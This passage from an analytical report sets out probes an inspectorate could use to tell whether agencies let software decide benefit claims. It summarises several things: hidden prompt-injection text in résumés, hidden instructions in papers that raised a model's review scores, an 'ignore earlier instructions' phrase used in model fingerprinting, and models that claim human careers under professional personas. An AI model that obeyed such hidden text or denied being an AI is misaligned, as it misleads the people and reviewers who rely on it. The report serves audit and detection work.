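Policy B is closer to the invented agreement, because it lets software help but leaves the judgment to people. The organizers hid instructions in every paper but acted on hits only under Policy A. Under Policy B, a reviewer was allowed to give the paper to a model, judge it without the model's help and then have the model polish the review. The phrases might enter the review at that last stage, so a hit would not have shown whether the reviewer or the model had judged the paper. Even under Policy A, the organizers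 claimed only that a flagged reviewer had used a model at some point while composing the review.

### A job advertisement hidden in a résumé

Employers seldom send applicants long replies, so a planted phrase usually has no text to appear in. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School designed an experiment that instead examines which applicants are selected. It involves applying to thousands of jobs and adding the text of the job advertisement to half of the résumés in a form that only a machine reads. Software that compares résumés with the advertisement should rate those résumés as excellent matches, while a recruiter sees ordinary ones.

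If only people read the applications, résumés with and without the hidden advertisement should do equally well, apart from luck. If those with the advertisement do better by more than luck would explain, software must have read them and affected who was chosen. The experiment also varies the applicants' race and gender to test whether screening software affects some groups differently. The hidden advertisement is closer than a planted phrase to what an inspectorate needs, because it tests whether software influenced the outcome and not just the wording of the reply.

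The size of the gap would still be hard to interpret. If employers contacted 24% of ordinary applicants and 27% of those with the hidden advertisement, 30% of employers might use software that gives the hidden text a ten-point advantage, or 60% might use software that gives it a five-point advantage. Some other employers' software might detect the hidden text and reject the applicant, which would shrink the gap or even reverse it.

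A gap would also not show that software made the final choice. A recruiter might search a database of applicants for "Python", read the twenty résumés that come up, and carefully choose three. Applicants who used hidden text would be more likely to be among the twenty, but a person would still have chosen the three. However, nobody would have read the applications the search left out, and those are the refusals a delegation limit is meant to cover.

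The Mack Institute, the Wharton center that funds the project, still listed it as a research proposal in July 2026 on its page *The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring*. Only the design appears to be public, so there is no evidence yet on whether the design works.

*Recruiters Say Hiding AI-Friendly White Text in Your Resume Doesn't Work* (Shibu, 2025) retells an anecdote from the *New York Times* about a recent graduate who got one interview from 60 applications, then added hidden text to her resume and got six from the next 30. Luck alone would rarely produce such a large difference. But she did not assign the hidden text at random, she may have applied for different kinds of jobs the second time, and a newspaper is more likely to find people for whom the trick worked.

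### Applicants who hide text for their own ends

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for hidden text in 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector first found tiny or camouflaged text, then had a language model judge whether it was meant to manipulate screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

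More than 90% of these contained hidden information, such as lists of skills, rather than commands to an AI. Some of it was text from job requirements, much as in Rock's experiment. Résumés from 2019, before screening by language models, already had hidden keywords aimed at simpler software. In the longer-running of the two datasets, the share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

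The true share could be lower or higher than 1%. From manual checks, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 86% of the detector's flags were correct, which would bring the share down to about 0.9%. The false flags included decorative text and leftovers from file conversion. They also checked 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample of 100 can't rule out that up to about 3% of such résumés contain it, which would be more cases than they found. Shibu reports company figures of 1% at the hiring platform Greenhouse and about 10% at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup.

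The study can't show whether hidden text helped anyone get a job. The Russian news report *В 1% резюме нашли скрытые prompt-инъекции* (2026) notes that the data did not include hiring outcomes and that some applicants may simply have used a template with hidden content.

Hidden text that applicants add themselves shouldn't cause false positives in a random-phrase test, since they don't know which phrase the tester drew. In an experiment like Rock's, rival applicants' hidden text could shrink a real gap between the two halves of the résumés, but it wouldn't create a false one, because it would affect both halves. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes experiments in which hidden self-praise improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did.

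Employers' efforts to detect hidden text are a bigger problem. HireEZ has built Zhang and colleagues' two detectors into its products. An employer's filter might delete a tester's hidden text, so the test finds nothing, or mark the applicant as a cheat. If résumés with hidden text did worse than the others, that would also suggest that software had read them, but a person could have found the text instead. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* describes how Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job.

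*ResumeShield* also cites evidence that hidden qualifications can work more reliably than hidden commands, because many hiring systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. Hidden commands might likewise fail when an inspectorate tests a benefits agency whose software extracts a diagnosis and a date from each medical report and discards the rest.

### What a hit proves

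A planted phrase that appears in a reply proves that software read the file and that a person or a program used the software's output in the reply. It does not prove that software made the decision, and neither does any other trace of machine reading or drafting.

An official at the benefits agency might have decided to refuse and then had a language model write the letter with the medical report as background. The invented agreement allows that, so treating the hit as a breach would be a false positive. The random draw doesn't prevent this kind of error. ICML's 0.0001 is the chance of a coincidental match and doesn't measure how likely it is that a flagged person made the judgment themselves.

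Hidden text that changes the outcome may suggest that a machine handled the request. When Rao and colleagues hid a line asking for a rating of 9 or 10 in each of 50 ICLR papers, a language model's average rating rose from 7.0 to 8.24. In a separate set of 50 rejected papers, it rose from 6.96 to 8.6. An inspectorate could send an agency a claim that plainly qualifies for a benefit and hide a sentence in its report saying that the claimant has fully recovered. If the agency refused the claim because of the recovery, nobody had checked the visible report with any care.

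Even then, an official might have made the decision. The invented agreement lets officials work from machine-made summaries, and one who read a summary that mentioned a full recovery might sensibly refuse the claim. The refusal would show that the official had relied completely on the software for the facts. If the agreement also required officials to read the claim themselves, the same refusal would come close to proving a breach. States that want to inspect with machine-only text would therefore do better to write that requirement into the rule.

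A missing phrase proves even less. The model may have ignored the instruction, a filter may have removed it, or an official may have edited the letter. A program that scores the answers on a claim form and sends a standard letter could never include the phrase, because it doesn't write its own text. An agency could let such a program refuse every claim without a phrase test detecting it. The test could also flag an agency whose officials decide each case themselves and use a chatbot only to make their letters more polite.

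## What can repeated requests, unusual cases and direct questions reveal?

A program that scores claim forms and sends standard letters will never repeat a planted phrase, but it still handles claims in a characteristic way. An inspectorate can study this by sending an agency the same claim many times, sending claims the agency's rules did not anticipate, and timing the replies. If the agency runs a chat service or answers emails, the inspectorate can also ask whether a person or a program is replying.

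### The same claim, many times

Suppose the inspectorate sends one disability claim 120 times, changing only the name, the address and a few words that don't matter. A program with fixed rules would give the same answer every time, but some of the officials' answers would differ.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote a book about this kind of scatter, which they call noise and define as unwanted differences between judgments of the same problem. An organization can measure it with a noise audit, giving the same cases to several professionals who normally handle such cases and comparing their answers.

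In remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes the exercise that drew him to the subject of noise. An insurance company wrote realistic cases, such as a financial firm seeking cover against fraud, and fifty underwriters set a premium for each. To measure the noise, he took two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. For premiums of $8,000 and $14,000, the difference is $6,000 and the average is $11,000, so they differ by 55%.

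*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that this was also the real median difference between the underwriters. The median difference between claims adjusters, who decide what to pay out, was 43%. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

Some of this scatter arises because one official is stricter than another, and the rest because each official's own judgment varies. *Noise*, an article for managers, lists mood, the weather and the time since the last meal among the causes of this variation, and adds that professionals often contradict their own earlier judgments of the same data.

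Varied answers to a repeated request don't prove that people are making the decisions, because language models also vary. A model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) turned the temperature down to 0 and repeatedly asked leading models of the time which of two parties should win a legal dispute. They used 500 hard questions drawn from real cases. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes chose different parties when asked exactly the same question.

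Newer models' answers vary too. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), two of Anthropic's models scored the same 89 passages five times each. The median spread of scores was 0.71 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 was steady largely because it gave almost everything a zero on one of the scales. An agency that refuses every claim would look just as steady, whether people or software made the decisions. The repeated claim therefore has to be a borderline one that the agency sometimes grants.

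The study closest to the benefits example comes from Poland, where local boards decide whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term care. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, running each model three times. On average, physicians granted this support in 3.7 of their ten cases, psychologists in 5.4 and the models in 3.6. The standard deviation was 2.0 for physicians, 2.2 for psychologists and 2.7 for the models.

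So the models varied at least as much as the experts. However, the models' figure combines seven different models, and an agency would probably use one, which should vary less. Wodziński and colleagues also found that, for both experts and models, ratings of how well a person functioned had no significant relationship with decisions to grant the support. A mismatch between the two is therefore not a sign that a machine made the decision.

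Since both groups vary, an inspectorate would learn more from whether the answers vary by official than from how much they vary overall. Suppose the agency grants 60% of the 120 claims and each of its twelve officials signs ten of the letters. If one model settled every claim, with the same 60% chance each time, each official's letters would contain six grants on average, with a standard deviation between officials of about 1.5 from chance alone. If the officials decided, and their personal grant rates differed with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that figure would rise to about 2.4, because the outcome would depend partly on who signed the letter.

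The timing of changes is a second clue, because officials get stricter or more lenient one at a time, whereas a model update could shift the answers under all twelve names overnight.

Both patterns can also occur without automation. Officials who follow a detailed checklist, or whose supervisor reviews every refusal, will make similar decisions. New guidance from head office can change everybody's answers in the same week. Conversely, an agency that runs different software in different regions could appear to have several officials with different habits. The insurer took part in its audit willingly, and the Polish experts were paid volunteers. None of these studies sent repeated claims from outside to find out who was deciding, so using repetition for that purpose is still a proposal.

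### A claim the form did not foresee

A claimant who wrongly ticks "can walk 200 meters" gives an agency contradictory information. A claim is a harder test for software with fixed rules if every answer is true but the rules still produce the wrong result.

Imagine that the disability form asks on how many days in the past month a relative or carer helped the claimant wash and dress, and tells claimants not to count hospital staff. A woman with advanced multiple sclerosis correctly writes 0 because she spent the whole month in hospital with pneumonia. Her discharge letter explains this and mentions that her husband has washed and dressed her for three years. The people who wrote the form did not anticipate a case like hers.

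The inspectorate would send this claim along with two others for comparison:

| Claim | An attentive official | A program that scores the form | A language model that reads the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home all month, 30 days of help | Grants | Grants | Grants |
| At home all month, 0 days of help, mild symptoms | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| In hospital all month, 0 days of help, letter describes three years of care | Grants, or writes to ask | Refuses | Probably grants, or asks |

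The entries are predictions that the inspectorate would have to check on real officials and software. If they are correct, an agency that grants the first claim and always refuses the third is not weighing the discharge letter. The cause could be a simple program, or an official who understands the problem but believes the rules leave no choice. As with the wrongly ticked box, a careless official would also fail and a good language model would probably pass, so this probe works best for detecting older software.

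Modern software may do no worse than people on odd cases. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the text. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% right when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Even on those unusual terms, they did better than every human group.

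Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and a third from the wording of the particular contract. This suggests that a model's mistakes will lean toward the usual. Different models, given different instructions, also kept returning the same answer, which the human readers often missed. An inspectorate could therefore look for claims on which thoughtful officials disagree but models agree.

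Suppose it finds twenty such claims. If officials split evenly, they would match the models' answer on fifteen or more only about 2% of the time. Matching on all twenty would be very hard to explain by luck.

The calculation depends on knowing how officials would split, and the Polish study shows how this could go wrong. To qualify, a person had to be unable to meet "basic life needs" without help. Most of the psychologists took this to include emotional and communication needs, whereas most of the physicians thought of getting out of bed, eating and dressing. Most of the models' answers matched the physicians' interpretation. A model might therefore refuse a claimant who can cook and dress but can barely communicate, and so might a board of physicians. An inspectorate that had calibrated its probe on psychologists would mistake the physicians' refusal for an automated decision.

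### Details that should not matter

Testers can also change something that a sensible official would ignore and see whether the decision changes. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measured how often language models changed their choice between two options after informal, social-media-style wording was added to the text. In realistic amounts, one type of informal wording changed a Llama model's choice 12% of the time. Each type alone changed a GPT model's choice about 2% of the time. Newer or larger models tended to change their choices less often, so this test may be becoming less useful.

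Wodziński and colleagues tested two changes on experts and models. They swapped a photograph of a calm or happy person for one of a distressed person, and they moved the bad news in a file to the beginning. Neither change had a significant effect on either group. They warn that their samples were small and that the changes may have been too subtle.

Variation among human officials also makes the results easy to misread. Two officials who each grant 60% of borderline claims will disagree about the same claim 48% of the time. If the inspectorate sends pairs of such claims that differ only in a bit of slang, randomly chosen officials will give different answers to nearly half the pairs, even if the slang has no effect. A model that changes its answer in 2% or 12% of pairs would look much more consistent. Those model rates come from a different task, and models would probably change their answers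 more often on borderline claims. Still, an inspector who treated every changed answer as a sign of software could end up accusing the agencies where people make the most decisions.

### Does the reply time follow the work?

An inspectorate could vary the length and difficulty of its claims, and how many it sends at once, to see whether these changes affect the reply time. An official needs longer for a forty-page claim than for a two-page one, and twelve officials can decide only so many claims in a day. Software finishes either claim in seconds or minutes.

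Varying the difficulty of claims is unlikely to work with a benefits agency. Suppose an easy claim takes an official ten minutes and a hard one takes sixty, but claims first wait in a queue for about fifteen working days, with a standard deviation of four days. The variation in waiting times would hide the fifty-minute difference. Even if the inspectorate sent 10,000 claims of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about 27 minutes, more than half the difference itself. Varying difficulty is more promising where replies come within minutes, as in a chat service.

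Varying the number of requests produces a larger signal. If 200 extra claims arrive one morning and each takes 40 minutes, twelve officials need about eleven hours each to clear them, which is more than a working day. That delay should show up in the replies to the next claims. It would also hold up real claimants by the same amount, which is a serious objection to the method.

Fast replies are much better evidence of automated decisions than slow ones. If a refusal arrives thirty seconds after someone submits forty pages, no official has read the file. A refusal after four minutes is less clear evidence, since the invented agreement allows officials to work from a computer-generated summary. Officials can also be quick when they do the work themselves. For example, Wodziński and colleagues note that the Polish boards sometimes assess a person in under ten minutes. A fast message saying that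 a form is missing might come from software that only checks for completeness.

A slow reply doesn't show that a person made the decision, because software can be programmed to wait. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with programs that replied after a short delay, which depended on the length of the messages. An agency could just as easily hold automated refusals until office hours. Its software might also decide claims at once and leave them in a queue for officials to sign. Reply times would then depend on the officials' workload, as they would if the officials had made the decisions. None of the experiments in this section timed an organization's replies to requests of controlled difficulty or volume, so this probe is only a proposed design.

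### Asking "are you an AI?"

A person who gets this question will usually say no, perhaps with some irritation. What software replies depends largely on its instructions.

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested sixteen models that their developers had released for anyone to run. Each model played a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a classical musician and a small business owner. Diep also tested each model in two neutral conditions, one with no role and one with instructions describing it as an AI assistant. Each model had fifty conversations per condition, with four questions in each, for a total of 19,200 responses. The questions were indirect, such as how the model had acquired its knowledge. Another language model judged whether the model acknowledged being an AI in each answer, and its judgments matched Diep's own in 168 of 177 checked cases.

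Under neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of responses. When they played a professional, the rate fell to 36.2%. It averaged 60% for a financial advisor and 24% for a neurosurgeon. Only 3.8% of the models playing a neurosurgeon acknowledged being an AI in answer to the first question, and some described a medical school and a surgical residency instead. Averages across the professional roles ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% depending on the model.

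The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In a second experiment, Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, and the rate rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%. The organization that deploys the software writes these instructions, so it can strongly influence whether an inspector gets a truthful answer.

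If a chat service says it is an AI, that is strong evidence that software is answering, since people seldom claim to be machines except as a joke. The lack of such an admission is much weaker evidence that a person is answering. Suppose half of all agencies use a model with a professional persona in their chat service, and the other half use people. If a model admits to being an AI 36% of the time, getting no admission lowers the chance that a particular service is software only from 50% to 39%. If the rate is 3.8%, it lowers the chance only to 49%. Both rates come from questions about expertise, and asking directly "are you an AI?" might produce more admissions. Diep tested models directly rather than any organization's chat service, and used one wording for each role.

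A longer conversation doesn't solve the problem. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, each participant exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was human. The 284 participants were undergraduates or paid volunteers from an online panel, and 1,023 conversations counted toward the results. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang, participants judged it to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, they chose it 36% of the time.

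Most of the participants' strategies helped little. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked directly whether the other party was human in 19%. They did best when they made a strange remark or tried a well-known trick for overriding a model's instructions, though few did this. An inspectorate could copy these rarer strategies, but testers posing as ordinary claimants would stand out if they used them.

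Even an agency's admission that it uses software would not show whether software or officials refuse claims, because the agency may use software to answer questions about opening hours and have officials decide every claim.

### Asking which model is answering

Computer security specialists often work out which operating system a machine runs by sending it odd messages and studying its reactions. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) adapted this method to applications that use a language model. A good question has to produce different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever instructions the application gives that model. They began with about 50 candidate questions and kept eight. A program then used the answers to identify which of 42 model versions the application was running, with more than 95% accuracy.

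Asking a model its name did not work well by itself. Several models gave a competitor's name, probably because their developers had trained them on that competitor's output. Answers to "Who created you?" were more consistent, even when they were false. Pasquini and colleagues also found that models differed in useful ways when given requests they should refuse, questions in a mixture of languages, and questions that began with a command to ignore earlier instructions.

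LLMmap's developers tested it only on applications they had simulated, and they say anyone using it on a real application should have the owner's permission. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) later used LLMmap for a harder task, tracing a modified model back to the one it came from. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in 5 of 22 cases and among the top three in 11.

LLMmap's main version always picks one of its 42 models, so it would name a model even if an official had answered its eight questions. A second version compares answers with a growing database and can potentially detect when none of its entries match. An inspectorate would need something like the second version, plus a collection of answers from real officials.

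Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked on a related problem. Many companies sell access to the same model, and a seller could cut its costs by running a degraded version. Gao and colleagues collect replies from the seller and from a trusted copy of the model, then measure how far apart the two sets are:

distance = (average overlap within the trusted replies) + (average overlap within the seller's replies) − 2 × (average overlap between the two sets)

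The overlap of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions where they have the same word or word fragment. Suppose two trusted replies overlap in 12 places on average, two of the seller's in 11, and one of each in 9. The distance is 12 + 11 − (2 × 9) = 5. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero. The test compares the measured distance with the distances that arise by chance between two sets of trusted replies.

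The test used about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts and detected changes such as compressing the model or marking its output in a median of 77.4% of simulations. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them served models that differed from the versions Meta had released.

Researchers have since improved on this. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the seller, but about a hundred from the tester's own copy of the model. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask obscure factual questions at the edge of what a model knows. On such questions, a model often repeats a wrong answer that other models don't give. In one comparison, four models repeated their own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

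Suppose the genuine model disagrees with its own earlier answers on at most 12% of the questions. A seller running that model should then give about 12 mismatches or fewer on 100 questions, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 30 mismatches would be far too many. Fang and colleagues used this kind of test on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have made financial sense for a seller and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. Those 16 trials are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%, although another 30 trials under varied settings also produced no false alarms. They also tested 28 services from six resellers and flagged seven.

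These are the only probes here that researchers have used on outside organizations, and they do seem to catch sellers that don't supply the model they advertise. But those sellers openly supplied language models, so researchers didn't have to work out whether a person was answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) likewise examines whether resellers supply the model they advertise. The methods also need many free-text replies, which a benefits agency that sends standard letters doesn't provide. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that, even with resellers, tests that rely only on output are often not robust when a provider swaps models in realistic ways.

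Fang and colleagues' idea could still be useful where an agency answers emails. An inspectorate might include an obscure question, such as what year a small-town clinic opened. An official would look it up, guess or ignore it. If the reply gave the same wrong year that a particular model always gives, and this happened with several more questions, software almost certainly supplied the answers.

### Assistants, old software and scripts

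A wrong date can identify a model, but like a planted phrase, it may appear because an official used a chatbot only to draft the email. Repeated requests are less vulnerable to this problem, because a drafting tool doesn't change which claims an official grants. If an official instead asks the chatbot for a recommendation each time, then the more she follows it, the more her decisions will resemble the chatbot's and those of colleagues who do the same. That resemblance is roughly what the inspectorate wants to measure.

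An inspector who looks only for signs of a language model will miss old rule-based software. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, passed as human in 23% of Jones and Bergen's Turing test games, slightly more often than GPT-4o without a persona. In an earlier experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), it did better than GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4. Rule-based software that decides benefits claims can't be identified by its knowledge of obscure facts or its prose style, so repeated requests and unforeseen cases are the probes most likely to expose it.

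People who follow scripts look like machines in these tests. A call-center worker who must choose from twenty approved replies will answer a strange remark politely but irrelevantly, give the same answer every time, and perhaps decline to say anything about herself. An official with a strict scoring sheet will make no exception for a woman who spent the month in hospital, just as a program would. The people who draft the agreement have to settle whether that official has "decided" anything, because no probe can distinguish a person applying a formula from a program applying the same one.

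The inspectorate can reduce these problems by combining tests whose results would have different innocent explanations. If officials use a scoring sheet, that would explain identical answers to requests sent under twelve names, but not refusals that arrive within seconds on a Sunday night. An automatic check for missing forms would explain the fast replies, but it wouldn't explain why the decisions match those of language models on twenty claims that officials disagree about.

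| Probe | What would point to automated judgment | Innocent explanation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same claim many times | Grant rates that don't differ between officials, or that shift for all of them at once | Checklist, shared supervisor, new guidance | Moderate in principle; an insurer measured its own staff's noise, but the method is a proposal for finding out who decides |
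| Claim the rules did not foresee | Constant refusals that ignore an explanation in the file | Hurried official, or one who feels bound by the rules | Moderate against rule-based software, weak against language models; only proposed |
| Irrelevant detail | Decisions that change with wording alone | Ordinary differences between officials | Weak, and weaker with newer models; tried on models and on a small group of experts, not on an organization |
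| Controlled difficulty or volume | Replies too fast for anyone to have read the file | Automatic check for completeness, or an official reading a summary | Strong for very fast replies, almost none for slow ones; only proposed |
| "Are you an AI?" | An admission | Software that handles inquiries while officials decide | Strong that software is answering, weak on who decides; a denial is worth little; tried on models directly |
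| Questions that identify a model | Answers that match a known model's habits, including its mistakes | Official who drafts replies with a chatbot | Good for checking companies that sell models, and tried on them; untried for telling officials from software |

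## How many requests does a reliable finding need?

An agency that lets software decide every refusal is easier to catch than one that lets software decide one refusal in a hundred, because most probes sent to the second agency will reach an official. The number of probes an inspectorate needs depends on the smallest share of automated refusals it wants to detect and on how well its probes work.

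Let a be the share of cases that software decides and s the sensitivity, the chance that a probe leaves its mark when software did decide. A probe then produces a hit with probability a × s. If officials never trigger the probe by accident, and the probes are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them miss is (1 − as)^n, so:

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − as)^n

Suppose software decides 10% of an agency's disability claims and s is 0.8. One probe has an 8% chance of a hit. Ten probes have a 57% chance of at least one hit, and 36 have a 95% chance. If software decides only 1% of claims, the inspectorate needs 373 probes for a 95% chance.

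| Share of cases software decides | Probes needed if s = 0.8 | If s = 0.5 | If s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 11 | 29 |
| 10% | 36 | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 373 | 598 | 1,497 |

Veterinary inspectors use the same formula to decide whether a country's cattle are free of a disease (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). They choose a low rate of infection, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely their tests would be to find at least one case if the disease were that common.

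A single hit doesn't show that automation has reached the rate the inspectorate planned for. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same point about disease. If software decided only 1% of claims, 36 probes would produce a hit about a quarter of the time. Under the invented agreement, one automated refusal is a breach, so a genuine hit would prove a breach but not how large it is.

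### What no hits mean

Suppose the inspectorate sends 300 probes and gets no hits. If a × s were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the inspectorate can be roughly 95% confident that a × s is no higher than 1%. Dividing 1% by s gives the upper limit on a, the share of cases that software decides. If s is 0.8, the limit is 1.25%. If s is 0.2, the limit is 5%, and if s is 0.01, software could be deciding every case. The inspectorate can't work out s from these 300 replies, so it must estimate s separately.

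Even a large number of negative tests can be weak evidence that something is absent if it is rare. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie*, a brain disease of sheep, calculated how often countries with the European average of 0.65 cases per thousand tests would find nothing. With a perfect test, a country that tested 1,933 sheep would find no cases 30% of the time, and one that tested 4,092 would find none 7% of the time. If surveillance caught only half the cases, the figures would be 53% and 26%.

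No number of probes can show that an agency never automates a refusal. EU law on scrapie allows for the same limit in testing for disease. According to *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic*, the rules replaced the idea of a scrapie-free country with that of a country with negligible risk. The states in the invented agreement would likewise have to choose what share of automated refusals they want inspections to rule out.

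### Estimating sensitivity

The inspectorate can estimate s by testing probes on software it runs itself. If 40 of 50 trial probes leave their mark, s is probably between 0.66 and 0.90, and 300 probes without a hit would put the upper limit on a between 1.1% and 1.5%. That uncertainty is small, and a bigger risk is that the agency's software differs from the trial software. Rao and colleagues' hidden instructions, for example, worked far less often in the middle of a paper than at the end.

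An inspectorate may not find out that its estimate is wrong. Meletis and colleagues point out that disease models sometimes rely on best guesses about a test's sensitivity, and that a missed infection is always consistent with an imperfect test.

The formula also assumes that probes fail independently, but a filter that deletes hidden text will defeat every probe that relies on it. If there is a 20% chance that the agency has such a filter, the chance of a hit can't exceed 80%, even with 10,000 of these probes. Adding a different kind of probe would help more than sending another thousand that rely on hidden text.

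Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of AI models to measure when extra requests help. They varied the number of requests, the size of the auditor's detection program and how much of the model's internal workings the auditor could see. In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups. More requests reduced the error considerably, while seeing inside the model helped little.

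In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. When the auditor saw only a yes or no, its detector did no better than chance, whether it used one query per model or 1,400. The detector improved only when the auditor could see more, such as the score behind the answer.

A third task was to detect lies told by language models. A common score for detectors is the chance that they rank a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with both the larger set of transcripts and internal access. But detectors with the most data and access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. An inspectorate that tunes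 its probes on one kind of software could see a similar drop on another kind.

These were audits of models, not organizations, and the auditors could not choose their questions to suit the task. An inspectorate can choose claims that officials and software would decide differently, but if it can't find any, sending more claims won't help.

### When officials trigger the probe too

Suppose tired officials overlook the hospital consultant's letter in 10% of the probes they decide. Suppose also that 50 of 1,000 agencies let software decide all their refusals, and that s is 0.8.

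The inspectorate sends one probe to each agency. It gets 40 hits from the 50 automated agencies and 95 from the other 950, so only 30% of the hits come from automated agencies. It then sends a second probe to the 135 agencies that produced a hit. If the two results are independent, about 32 of the automated agencies and 9.5 of the others produce another hit. An agency with two hits therefore has a 77% chance of being automated.

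The result depends heavily on the starting share, or base rate. If half of all agencies were automated, a single hit would mean an 89% chance that the agency was automated. The inspectorate will therefore get more reliable findings if it begins with agencies it already has some reason to suspect.

False positives cause more trouble when software decides only a few cases. If officials trigger the probe with probability f, the expected share of hits is:

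as + (1 − a)f

With s = 0.8 and f = 10%, an agency with no automation has a hit rate of 10%, and one that automates 10% of its cases has a hit rate of 17%. To have a 95% chance of detecting the automation and a 5% chance of accusing an innocent agency, the inspectorate needs about 250 probes instead of 36. If the agency automates 1% of its cases, the hit rate is 10.7%, and the inspectorate needs about 20,000 probes instead of 373.

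It also needs to know f very precisely. If this agency's officials overlook the letter 11% of the time instead of 10%, an agency with no automation would appear to automate more than 1% of its cases. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* describes the same problem with tests for tapeworm infection. With 500 people tested, a region can have up to 14 positives and still count as meeting a 1% target. The limit for the test on pigs is 7, because that test gives fewer false positives. If inspectors misjudge the false-positive rate, they set the wrong limit.

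Finding rare automation therefore requires a probe that officials almost never trigger. Planted phrases come close to this, but only if officials don't use software to draft their letters. ICML put its risk of even one accidental match with planted phrases at one in ten thousand.

### Probes sent to the same office

Probes sent to one office are seldom independent, because the same few officials may handle them, under the same supervisor and with the same software. In the example of the 1,000 agencies, suppose that an official who overlooked the first letter has a 50% chance of overlooking the second, perhaps because she never opens attachments. The second round would then produce about 47 false hits instead of 9.5, and the chance that an agency with two hits is automated would fall from 77% to about 40%.

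Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a standard correction for samples that come in groups, such as cows from the same herd:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of samples from each group, and ρ measures how alike samples from the same group are, from 0 if the group makes no difference to 1 if they are identical. Dividing the total sample size by D, the design effect, gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative.

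If the inspectorate sends 30 probes to each of ten offices and ρ is 0.2, D is 6.8, and the 300 probes give as much information as about 44 independent ones. With no hits and s = 0.8, the inspectorate could rule out only automation above about 8%, compared with 1.25% if all 300 probes were independent. Stevenson notes that values of ρ above 0.4 are uncommon, but his examples concern health and similar outcomes. An office that installs software for one claim probably uses it for the next, so ρ could be much higher here. At ρ = 1, the 300 probes would give only as much information as ten independent ones. The inspectorate would do better to send a few probes to each of many offices.

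### Testing many agencies

Suppose the inspectorate sends ten probes to an agency, and officials trigger each one 10% of the time. If the inspectorate accuses any agency that triggers four or more, it will wrongly accuse an innocent agency 1.3% of the time. That may be acceptable when testing one agency, but testing 1,000 innocent agencies would lead to about 13 false accusations.

To keep the chance of even one false accusation below 5%, the inspectorate would have to require seven hits out of ten. It would still catch 88% of the agencies that automate every refusal. But its chance of catching an agency that automates only half its refusals would fall from 73% to 10%.

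Kline and colleagues instead accepted a small expected share of false accusations, which let them single out 23 companies. An inspectorate could also treat hits as leads and follow them up with a different kind of probe, or ask for records if the agreement allows it. Meletis and colleagues explain that disease inspectors usually assume their surveillance gives no false positives, because they investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out.

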